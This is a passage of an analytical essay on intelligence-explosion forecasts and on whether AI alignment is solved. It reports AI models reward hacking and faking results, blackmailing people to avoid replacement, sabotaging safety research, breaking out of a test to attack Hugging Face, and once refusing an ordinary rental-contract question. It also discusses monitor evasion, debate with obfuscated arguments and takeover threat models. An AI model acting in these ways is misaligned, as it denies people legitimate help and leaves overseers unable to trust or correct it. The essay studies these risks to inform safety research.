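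Forethought captures this in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The time each doubling takes follows from it:

- For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
- By then, the same hardware runs twice as many researchers, so the time needed is multiplied by 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

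With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up, while with r = 0.8 each takes 1.19 times as long and progress slows. Progress can still be very fast for a while as it slows. If the first doubling takes a month, seven doublings (a 128-fold improvement) take about 12.5 months with r = 0.8, compared with about 5 months with r = 1.2.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if AI does all the research, progress can slow down when returns diminish fast enough. An intelligence explosion is therefore not guaranteed once a machine can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one.

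### Where the estimate of r comes from

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Epoch AI did this for computer vision and got 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. In March 2025 Forethought put r for AI software at about 1 to 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stops growing.

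Five months later, Davidson and Houlden started from the computer vision figure and adjusted it step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | none | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | lowered by judgement | 3 |
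| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware with easy improvements to find | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

They treat any value of r from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that r is above 1 when AI takes over the research. The median is less secure than it looks in the table, because the doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the other steps stay the same, r is 1.5 with the higher figure and 1.02 with the lower one, which is almost exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down.

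### From r to a shorter wait

Davidson and Houlden's forecast depends on three other quantities, one of which is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over all AI research. They use a range of 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8.

The estimate also depends on how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel, since some duplicate each other's work and all share the same chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, with a median p of 0.3, which makes progress only 23 per cent faster. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The simpler formula assumes p = 1. Using p = 0.3 instead makes the change in pace much gentler but keeps its direction. Each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, rather than 0.89, for r = 1.2, and 1.05 times as long, rather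 than 1.19, for r = 0.8.

The last quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling, which they estimate at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Part of this comes from the gap between the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime and the 10^28 FLOP they assume it takes to train the first AI able to do all the research. The rest is a guess about how much better than a brain a machine could learn, which they call a "massive remaining uncertainty". In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling.

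They estimate about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate, which includes the effect of growing computing power. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a new paradigm.

Most of this comes from the assumed initial jump in pace, with AI researchers making progress eight times as fast on the day they take over. At the median values, r drops to 1 after about seven doublings, and by then software is improving only about 15 per cent faster than just after the jump. In the median case, the result therefore depends more on the size of that jump than on whether r is above 1.

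The compression also can't begin until an AI can do all AI research, so it shortens only the wait after that point. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is then six years away at recent rates of progress. At three years of progress per year, the wait would be two years instead of six. Six years isn't an absurd choice. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate Davidson and Houlden use, thinks six years of progress at recent rates might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

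Less capable AI could shorten the earlier part of the wait by doing some of the research. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusion did not change when they tried a version of the model in which AI takes over research gradually. But a forecaster who applies the full speed-up to every year from now on assumes that the AI researchers already exist.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers would still need computing power to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If AI provides 900 times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might be idle while they wait for computing time.

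How serious this is depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that research input is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With computing power fixed, 900 times the labour then gives 30 times the input, and adding labour can raise the input without limit. (They get a speed-up of 15 from this formula after allowing for duplicated work.) An illustrative formula for inputs that substitute poorly is 2LC / (L + C), where L is labour and C is computing power, both set to 1 today. With this formula and computing power fixed, 900 times the labour gives just under twice the input, and no amount of labour can double it.

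Both formulas describe today's research equally well, so we can't tell which is right from a company's present state. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In another attempt, AI researchers estimated that they would progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests labour can replace a fair amount of computing power, though only a few people were asked, and they were guessing about conditions they had not worked under.

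Forethought offers several replies. When software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computation, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can often predict the results of large runs from small ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. AI researchers could also check experiments for mistakes beforehand, stop them as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better prompts and programs around the model.

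It responds similarly to the objection that training a new model, which can take months, would limit how quickly one generation can produce the next. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to improve the model. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the chance of making three years of progress in one year changed by about one percentage point.

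These replies don't deal with the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that the most important algorithmic improvements save more computation at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme version to show why that matters:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, better algorithms help until A reaches 10, then have no effect until someone builds more data centres. Nobody thinks the real relationship is this strict, but if it is at all similar, a software-only explosion would stop early, and the wait would depend mainly on how fast computing power grows. Forethought accepts that returns might diminish more steeply on fixed hardware, and the reduction from 3 to 1.7 in the table is an attempt to allow for this.

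An AI company could learn a lot about this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues propose that experiment and a much cheaper survey, which would ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Whether ideas get too hard to find

The philosopher David Thorstad grants in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks predicting such growth requires a great deal of evidence, because fast growth often levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would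 become infinite in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so the easy ones are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent vastly more on that research. He argues that giving the work to machines wouldn't help much, because the remaining discoveries are hard no matter who or what works on them.

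Forethought's model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so the disagreement is about how quickly. Thorstad's semiconductor example implies that r was about 5. Moore's law is a doubling about every two years, or roughly 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If each doubling took 18 times as much effort at the end as at the start, the effort grew by about 14 or 15 per cent per doubling, which gives that value of r. Forethought reports similar figures from earlier work by Davidson, about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips since 2006, though it warns that these may be too high. The 18-fold fall in productivity would have been slow enough for a feedback loop to overcome if better chips had been able to do all the research and build the factories.

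So this example doesn't show that r is below 1 for AI software. It may well be below 1 for drugs and crops, and software could come to resemble them once researchers have found the easier improvements. Thorstad has a stronger argument that a small decline in productivity becomes a large one when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. He allows that this may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objection is therefore strong against the claim that growth could continue without limit, but much weaker against the claim that AI could make three years of progress in one year.

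He also argues that a process can only go as fast as its slowest parts allow. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. The same arithmetic helps interpret what AI companies report about their own research.

### What companies have measured so far

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. That does not imply a fivefold speed-up in research, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes 40 per cent of the time on a research project and AI cuts that time by four-fifths. The project then takes 68 per cent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Even if writing code took no time at all, the speed-up would be only about 1.7 times. Claude's share of the code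 can also rise because people ask for code they would not have bothered to write themselves.

Other measures of output and productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, however, staff estimated their productivity gain at about a factor of 4, and technical workers who answered a 2026 METR survey reported factors of 1.4 to 2. Both productivity figures are subjective estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of 4 is very likely too high.

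Anthropic has since tried to measure research more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The estimate is again a share of the work, not a measure of how much faster research goes. If the work Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time and now takes none, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before.

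OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

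Both companies are judging themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) arranged an outside test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days for each paper, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments, and web access. The human researchers then graded the results as they would if reviewing for a conference.

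The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with time to spare and more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

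Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the result could quickly go out of date. Agents have already beaten human experts at scored AI research tasks, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, but they couldn't decide what evidence would answer a question or notice that an approach had failed.

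### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would now accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power. In their model, it would if the product of three numbers were greater than 1: the return to research, the amount by which more capable AI raises research effort, and the amount by which better algorithms raise capability.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points, so the last number is 6.5. The loop is then self-sustaining if one more point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

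For comparison, they take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If the productivity multiplier rose from 1 to the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, it grew by about 9 per cent per point. It would have had to reach about 12 to meet the threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although they think it is getting stronger.

The conclusion seems right but depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI has more recently estimated, and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so an increase of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But if the true productivity gain is the factor of 2 at the top of METR's survey, the increase per point is only about 4 per cent, which is below both thresholds.

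An acceleration could also be narrow. AI may get much better at tasks that a computer can score, including many that improve AI software, while it improves slowly at everything else. Some of those gains are tightly limited. For example, a program that already uses chips at half of their maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end when the parts AI can't improve hold back the rest. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would bring superintelligence closer only if it spread to work without a clear score, perhaps because the AIs doing research discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

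## Judging how near alignment is to being solved

Researchers who call alignment nearly solved and researchers who say nobody knows how to solve it may agree about the results of every experiment. They often mean different things by "solved", and the word covers at least three grades of success:

- Test grade: current models behave well in tests.
- Oversight grade: there is evidence that a method holds where humans cannot check the work.
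- General grade: there is a sound argument that a method holds at any level of ability.

People can only test models on work that people can judge, so the test grade is weak evidence about a superintelligence. A developer about to train a system far more capable than its staff would need at least the oversight grade. The general grade would be safer, though most engineers work without anything that strong.

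A forum post, *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), relies on the test grade. It cites the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. It argues that ten years ago people had no way to convey to a computer what they really meant, and that now they do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has used two of the grades. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median human would want. That judgement is about today's models, while the essay's title refers to future ones. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment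 for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". In the same statement, he called the risk from present models low.

Jan Leike of Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving of the research organisation Resolution, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center all mean the oversight grade when they call alignment unsolved, but they disagree about how far away a solution is. Researchers at MIRI want something close to the general grade, an understanding that would justify confidence beforehand, because they think a failed superintelligence would leave nobody able to try again.

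### Training rewards what graders can see

Irving gave an example from Go in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. If developers train a Go program against a weak opponent of fixed strength, it soon learns moves that beat that opponent but that a better player would punish. It keeps winning in training while its Go gets worse, then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, who was once a good amateur, noticed the same bad habits in his own play after too many games against weak opponents. AlphaGo Zero avoided this by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, but a human grader doesn't improve with the model.

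The same process can reinforce cheating. Suppose a model can either attempt a task honestly or fake a result, and the grader misses one fake in ten. On an easy task that the model solves in 60 per cent of honest attempts, honesty earns a reward six times as often as faking, so training strengthens honesty. On a hard task that it solves in 5 per cent of honest attempts, faking earns a reward twice as often as honesty, so training strengthens faking. With a better grader that misses only one fake in fifty, honesty earns a reward more often on the hard task too, but faking regains the advantage once developers set tasks that the model solves in less than 2 per cent of honest attempts.

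Developers can also subtract points for every fake they catch. But then only the fakes the grader misses earn a reward, so the penalty can teach a model to avoid detection.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by MIRI (Rogero, 2026), reports results consistent with this. On one benchmark, models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes began cheating again on harder versions. Asking them to stop has had little effect. In a 2025 METR test, reward hacking occurred in 80 per cent of attempts with an ordinary prompt, and in 70 to 95 per cent when the prompt asked in various ways for honest work. Agents have sometimes mentioned such an instruction in their written reasoning and then ignored it. This weakens the argument from King Midas, since a model can understand what people mean and still do something else.

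OpenAI and Apollo Research tested more directly what one model had learned from training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 to hold certain beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then observed which it followed when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. One benchmark, SpecBench, found less reward hacking in more capable models. The software company Cursor found that reward hacking increased with capability, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, also found an increase, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Some of these differences may come from the tests, but since each exception involves a single developer's models, the results suggest that training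 choices matter and that more capable models don't automatically cheat more.

Developers have several partial remedies for reward hacking. Making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that cheating doesn't teach it to disobey. This works better than most remedies, but researchers have found gaps in it and poorly understand why it works. Monitoring a model's written reasoning also helps, as long as developers keep the monitor's verdict out of the training score, since including it would train the model to satisfy the monitor.

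Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack, or cheat on its training tasks, also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in chats would have concluded that the problem was gone.

The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that reward hacking could be easier to study than many other alignment problems because researchers have plenty of real cases to learn from. It also explains that success on checkable tasks wouldn't be enough, because a model that learns which misbehaviour people can detect may behave well only where they can detect it. For example, an AI adviser on a question with no clear answer might tell users whatever they want to hear.

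### Good behaviour beyond the range of supervision

Models learn good behaviour on work that people can judge, and developers need that behaviour to carry over to work that people can't. Irving saw a small failure of this kind around 2022, when he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained to answer factual questions. Sparrow had learned fairly well to avoid racist answers. After the team trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

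Sparrow was a weak model, and a much more capable one might apply a rule about answers to poems as well. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too much. He had recently asked one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models an ordinary question about his rental contract, and it refused because it misclassified the question as some kind of cyberattack.

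Irving and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, were already arguing about this at OpenAI in about 2018. Amodei's idea was to train a model to behave well and then scale it up, so that the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expects a sudden change somewhere between human and superhuman ability, and all the available data come from models below that point.

Irving says the leading companies plan to combine three kinds of work: training a model to have a good character, using models to help supervise models as their abilities grow, and watching closely for bad behaviour so they can correct it. If the character is good enough at the start, each model might help make the next one better, and small errors would shrink. If it starts slightly too far off, or if the training method favours bad behaviour in the long run, errors would grow instead. Nobody knows how good the character has to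 be at the start for errors to shrink. Irving thinks the plan could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who worked with Irving at DeepMind, has offered a reason to worry less. He argues that developers will mostly train models on tasks that last a week, or perhaps a month. Taking over the world would take longer, so training would never reward it and models would not learn to do it. In its strongest form, the argument is that models would not be motivated to seek power through long campaigns, because training strengthens whatever earned a reward and such campaigns never did.

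Irving calls the argument "completely wrong" because a plan that takes years, including the work of writing it, can be split into pieces that each take less than a week. His objection depends on the model being able to notice and repair its mistakes. A three-year plan has about 150 week-long pieces. If we assume for illustration that a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each piece and that a single failure ruins the plan, it succeeds about once in seven million attempts. If it instead notices each failure and can try every piece up to three times, with the same chance on each try, it succeeds 86 per cent of the time. A model trained on week-long tasks would learn to notice and repair mistakes in this way.

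That answers the claim that models would lack the ability, but it doesn't explain why a model would have such a goal. Irving argues that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so a model that plans well may pursue them as steps towards something else. He also sees no strong reason why a model that cheats in small ways would stop once it could do something much worse. Shah's argument therefore gives some reassurance about models whose goals end with the task, but very little about models that have learned to seek high scores by any available means.

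### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In debate, one form of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge decide. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because the honest side only needs to show the judge one flaw.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, tested this at OpenAI with human debaters. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem, one defending a false answer, before a judge who hadn't seen the background material. When Barnes found a trick that let the dishonest debater win, she changed the rules to stop it and ran more debates. She stopped several tricks this way, but then found one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater would present a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a flaw neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw,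 and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw could point it out.

Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains a mistake that neither side in a debate can locate. Suppose an argument has 500 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check five. If neither side knows where to look, the judge has a 1 per cent chance of finding the mistake. A sound argument of 500 steps would look the same to the judge, so a judge who rejected every long argument would also reject true conclusions that need one. A lie detector would help only if the model knew its conclusion was false, and training that rewards persuasion can favour obfuscated arguments whether or not the model knows.

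Irving thinks the same problem probably affects other kinds of scalable oversight, such as amplification, which divides a hard question into easier ones, and constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. They all depend on a model to find evidence both for and against a claim. A model can be far better than people at finding both kinds of evidence and still be much better at finding one than the other. Irving knows of no good solution.

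Trials with current models can't show whether obfuscated arguments will be a serious problem. When models debate each other, they become less accurate after a few turns, while people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. A company could therefore run many debates between today's models, find no obfuscated arguments, and learn little about how debate would work with more capable models. Irving wants researchers to study such obstacles with mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce them.

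### What developers' own tests show

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) makes the best case for optimism. Anthropic's main test is automated auditing, in which one model receives a scenario and tries to make the tested model misbehave. For example, the tested model may face an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by letting people come to harm. Another model then judges the record. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

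In early 2025 he was worried because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which some theories predicted would produce deceptive models with goals of their own. Several models from that period lied often, cheated on tests of their code, or resorted to blackmail in scenarios where they faced replacement. Over the rest of the year, each major Claude model did better on the audits than the one before, even though Anthropic kept expanding reinforcement learning. Models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Anthropic almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included the blackmail, by adding a modest amount of training data aimed at it.

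This is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning must make models behave worse. The models might have behaved better only because they had learned to recognise tests. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that made one model, Claude Opus 4.5, much more aware of being tested. The final model was both less aware and better behaved, so he thinks awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, though he does not claim to know whether this holds for other companies' models.

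Good results in one set of scenarios may not carry over to others. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* lists experiments in which Anthropic found frontier models covertly changing code, helping with fraud and manipulating information, as well as attempting blackmail. Measured improvement may also be too slow. In March 2026, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* concluded that more capable models were better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Rogero reports that Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, found flagrant or highly consequential cheating in nearly 2 per cent of the real coding sessions it examined. For illustration, if better training cut that rate to 0.2 per cent while agents took on 100 times as much work, the number of severe cases would still rise tenfold.

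Leike himself says that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. By his account, the progress of 2025 was on this easier version of the problem, and aligning models whose actions people no longer understand is still "an unsolved problem". Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard tasks without clear answers, and made little progress.

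### The incidents of 2026

In July, six months after Leike published his essay, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR judged that these agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Rogero adds that OpenAI's models had already been misusing an internal system for more than two months before anyone noticed, and that OpenAI continued training after repairing the system.

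The attack is strong evidence that reward hacking can lead to serious misconduct outside the test. It also counts against the part of the companies' plan that relies on watching models closely, because the earlier misuse went unnoticed for so long. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano described the harm from this and similar events as "very small-scale", though he thinks a much more capable system could do irreversible damage in the same way.

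In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during tests. Eastern Eye notes that the company had deliberately disabled the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards and that outside test environments were set up incorrectly. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, an Anthropic model that hacked another company wrongly thought it was in a simulation, while OpenAI's model knew what it was doing. A developer might prevent the Anthropic model's mistake by giving it better information, but a model that already has that information and acts anyway needs different training because its aims are at fault.

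Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound like a person and hides other important issues. The objection is fair, but the case for concern doesn't depend on the word. If training made an attack more likely because such attacks tend to raise scores, developers have to fix the training whether or not the model has anything like a human motive. Irving similarly argues that a takeover by a model that was "just roleplaying" would be about as bad as any other.

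Then in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. But the model failed them even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want it to pass, so not every new model continues the improvement that Leike measured in 2025.

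### Why informed researchers still disagree

Leike expects the change from current models to ones that can do alignment research to be gradual, so developers can adjust their methods along the way. He also thinks that instead of aligning a superintelligence directly, they could build a trustworthy system about as good as they are at alignment research and let it continue the work. According to his interviewer, Reed, Irving thinks the companies' plans might work but lack compelling evidence for the step from human to superhuman ability. Leike and Irving disagree mainly about that step. If ability grows smoothly and oversight keeps up, Leike's evidence from 2025 is a good guide to what comes next. If oversight fails suddenly at some level of ability, results could look excellent right up to that level.

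Like Leike, Hubinger thinks well of present models, but he shares much of Irving's worry about later ones. He fears a superintelligence that arises from AI improving AI, a process he says is happening faster than Anthropic expected. He sees no adequate plan for alignment, and his view deserves weight because he knows the unpublished work of a company that has invested heavily in it. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree". A company gains little by telling customers that it doesn't know how to control its future products, although some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing.

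Christiano helped invent training on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, though he speaks for himself. In his Hinton Lectures that November, he argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly, and the available fixes are "promising but partial". He thinks the agents' attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control.

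Christiano would put the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4 per cent. Two months later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1. The two questions aren't quite the same, and the large updates he describes from those months concern the speed of AI progress, so the higher number isn't evidence that he had found alignment harder than he expected.

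In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's concern, lists several reasons the scenario might not happen. An AI system might get its high score and have no further use for control. It might avoid a takeover because of the risks, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it. Mowshowitz suspects that many people doubt Christiano's claim that such an incident could grow until nobody could recover from it. The incident doesn't settle this, because the agents did not try to take over completely.

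By Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He puts the chance that his own centre's theoretical research succeeds closer to 10 per cent than to 50. Together, several weak approaches could still have a good chance of success. If three hypothetical, independent approaches each had a 40 per cent chance, the chance of at least one working would be 78 per cent. But approaches that share a weakness tend to fail together, and Irving expects obfuscated arguments to affect every form of scalable oversight. Backing methods that depend on different assumptions is therefore safer than backing several versions of the same method.

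MIRI's researchers are the most pessimistic. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be wrong, and that the result would be lethal. They expect human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like current understanding and methods. The best support for this view is that training selects for a model's behaviour, not its goals. Many different goals would lead a closely supervised model to behave well, but most of them would lead it to behave differently once supervision became ineffective. The reward hacking of 2026 is a modest example of this.

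The good behaviour of current models counts somewhat against MIRI's argument, because they have become very capable without pursuing any single goal ruthlessly. MIRI can answer that they are not yet capable enough for ruthlessness to succeed. That may be true, but it means that the behaviour of models below the dangerous level of capability can hardly ever weaken the argument. Better understanding could weaken it, since MIRI's prediction applies only to methods like today's. MIRI's "very likely" is also much stronger than the evidence allows. Researchers have shown several ways for training to go wrong, but nobody has measured how often it would produce disastrous goals in a superintelligence.

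The risk from misalignment also depends on how much effort people put into reducing it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the existential risk could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. Risk estimates are therefore hard to compare unless readers know how much effort each one assumes.

### Signs that the oversight grade had been reached

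Evidence for the oversight grade has to come from situations that imitate the missing ability to check. One way is to withhold the answer from the people who supervise. Experts know whether the work is right, non-experts supervise the model with a proposed method, and the experts then grade the outcome. Leike mentions a common measure, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result with the method − result with weak supervision) / (best possible result − result with weak supervision)

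If a model gets 60 per cent of answers right with weak supervision, would get 90 per cent with perfect supervision, and gets 84 per cent with the method being tested, the method has recovered 80 per cent of the gap. A high percentage would be convincing if it held on hard tasks without clear answers, as the model became more capable than its supervisors by a wider margin, and when the model had been trained to mislead them.

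Success against obfuscated arguments would be more specific evidence. Researchers could repeat Barnes's experiment with capable models and long arguments whose flaws neither side knows. The honest side should win far more often than chance, and its advantage should not disappear as the arguments get longer. The judge should also still accept sound arguments of the same length, because a method that rejects every complicated argument has not solved the problem.

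If alignment is getting closer to being solved, reward hacking should become rarer on the hardest tasks, where honest work seldom succeeds. Developers would have to measure it with checks that they never used in training and that the model had no chance to learn, because a falling rate on familiar checks could mean either that models cheat less or that people catch them less often.

Correct predictions would be the best evidence that researchers understand why a method works. Irving hopes to see one training method fail and another succeed against the same obstacle, first in theory or in small experiments and then in a company's own systems. A team could publish its prediction before a more capable model exists, and researchers outside the company could test it. They could also check whether agents at work stay within their authorised limits as often as predicted from the tests. If a method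 passed repeatedly on models that differed greatly in ability, there would be some reason to trust it on the next model.

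## Judging whether AI systems could finish alignment research in time

A developer with enough computing power to run a million AI researchers could put some of them to work on alignment. This is the main hope of people who think alignment would otherwise take longer to achieve than superintelligence. The same computing power that brings a dangerous system closer would also help people learn how to make it safe. Leike's proposal to hand alignment research over to a trustworthy AI researcher relies on this possibility.

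### Replacing the best human researchers

Joe Carlsmith compares a developer's capability frontier, the most capable system it has built, with its safety range, which extends up to the most capable system it knows how to make safe. The developer has to keep the frontier inside that range all the way to superintelligence. Once AI does AI research, the frontier can move very fast. If only people work on alignment, the safety range grows at human speed, and the developer must either hold back or build systems it doesn't know how to make safe.

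Carlsmith's goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. It need not be a superintelligence, and people can go on checking its work. He argues that if people could solve alignment by themselves, they could also solve it with this AI, because it supplies more labour of the same quality. Building it should also be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. The plan works only if several things are true:

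- The AI is good enough at alignment research, a young field with few examples to train on, and developers make the effort to draw that ability out.
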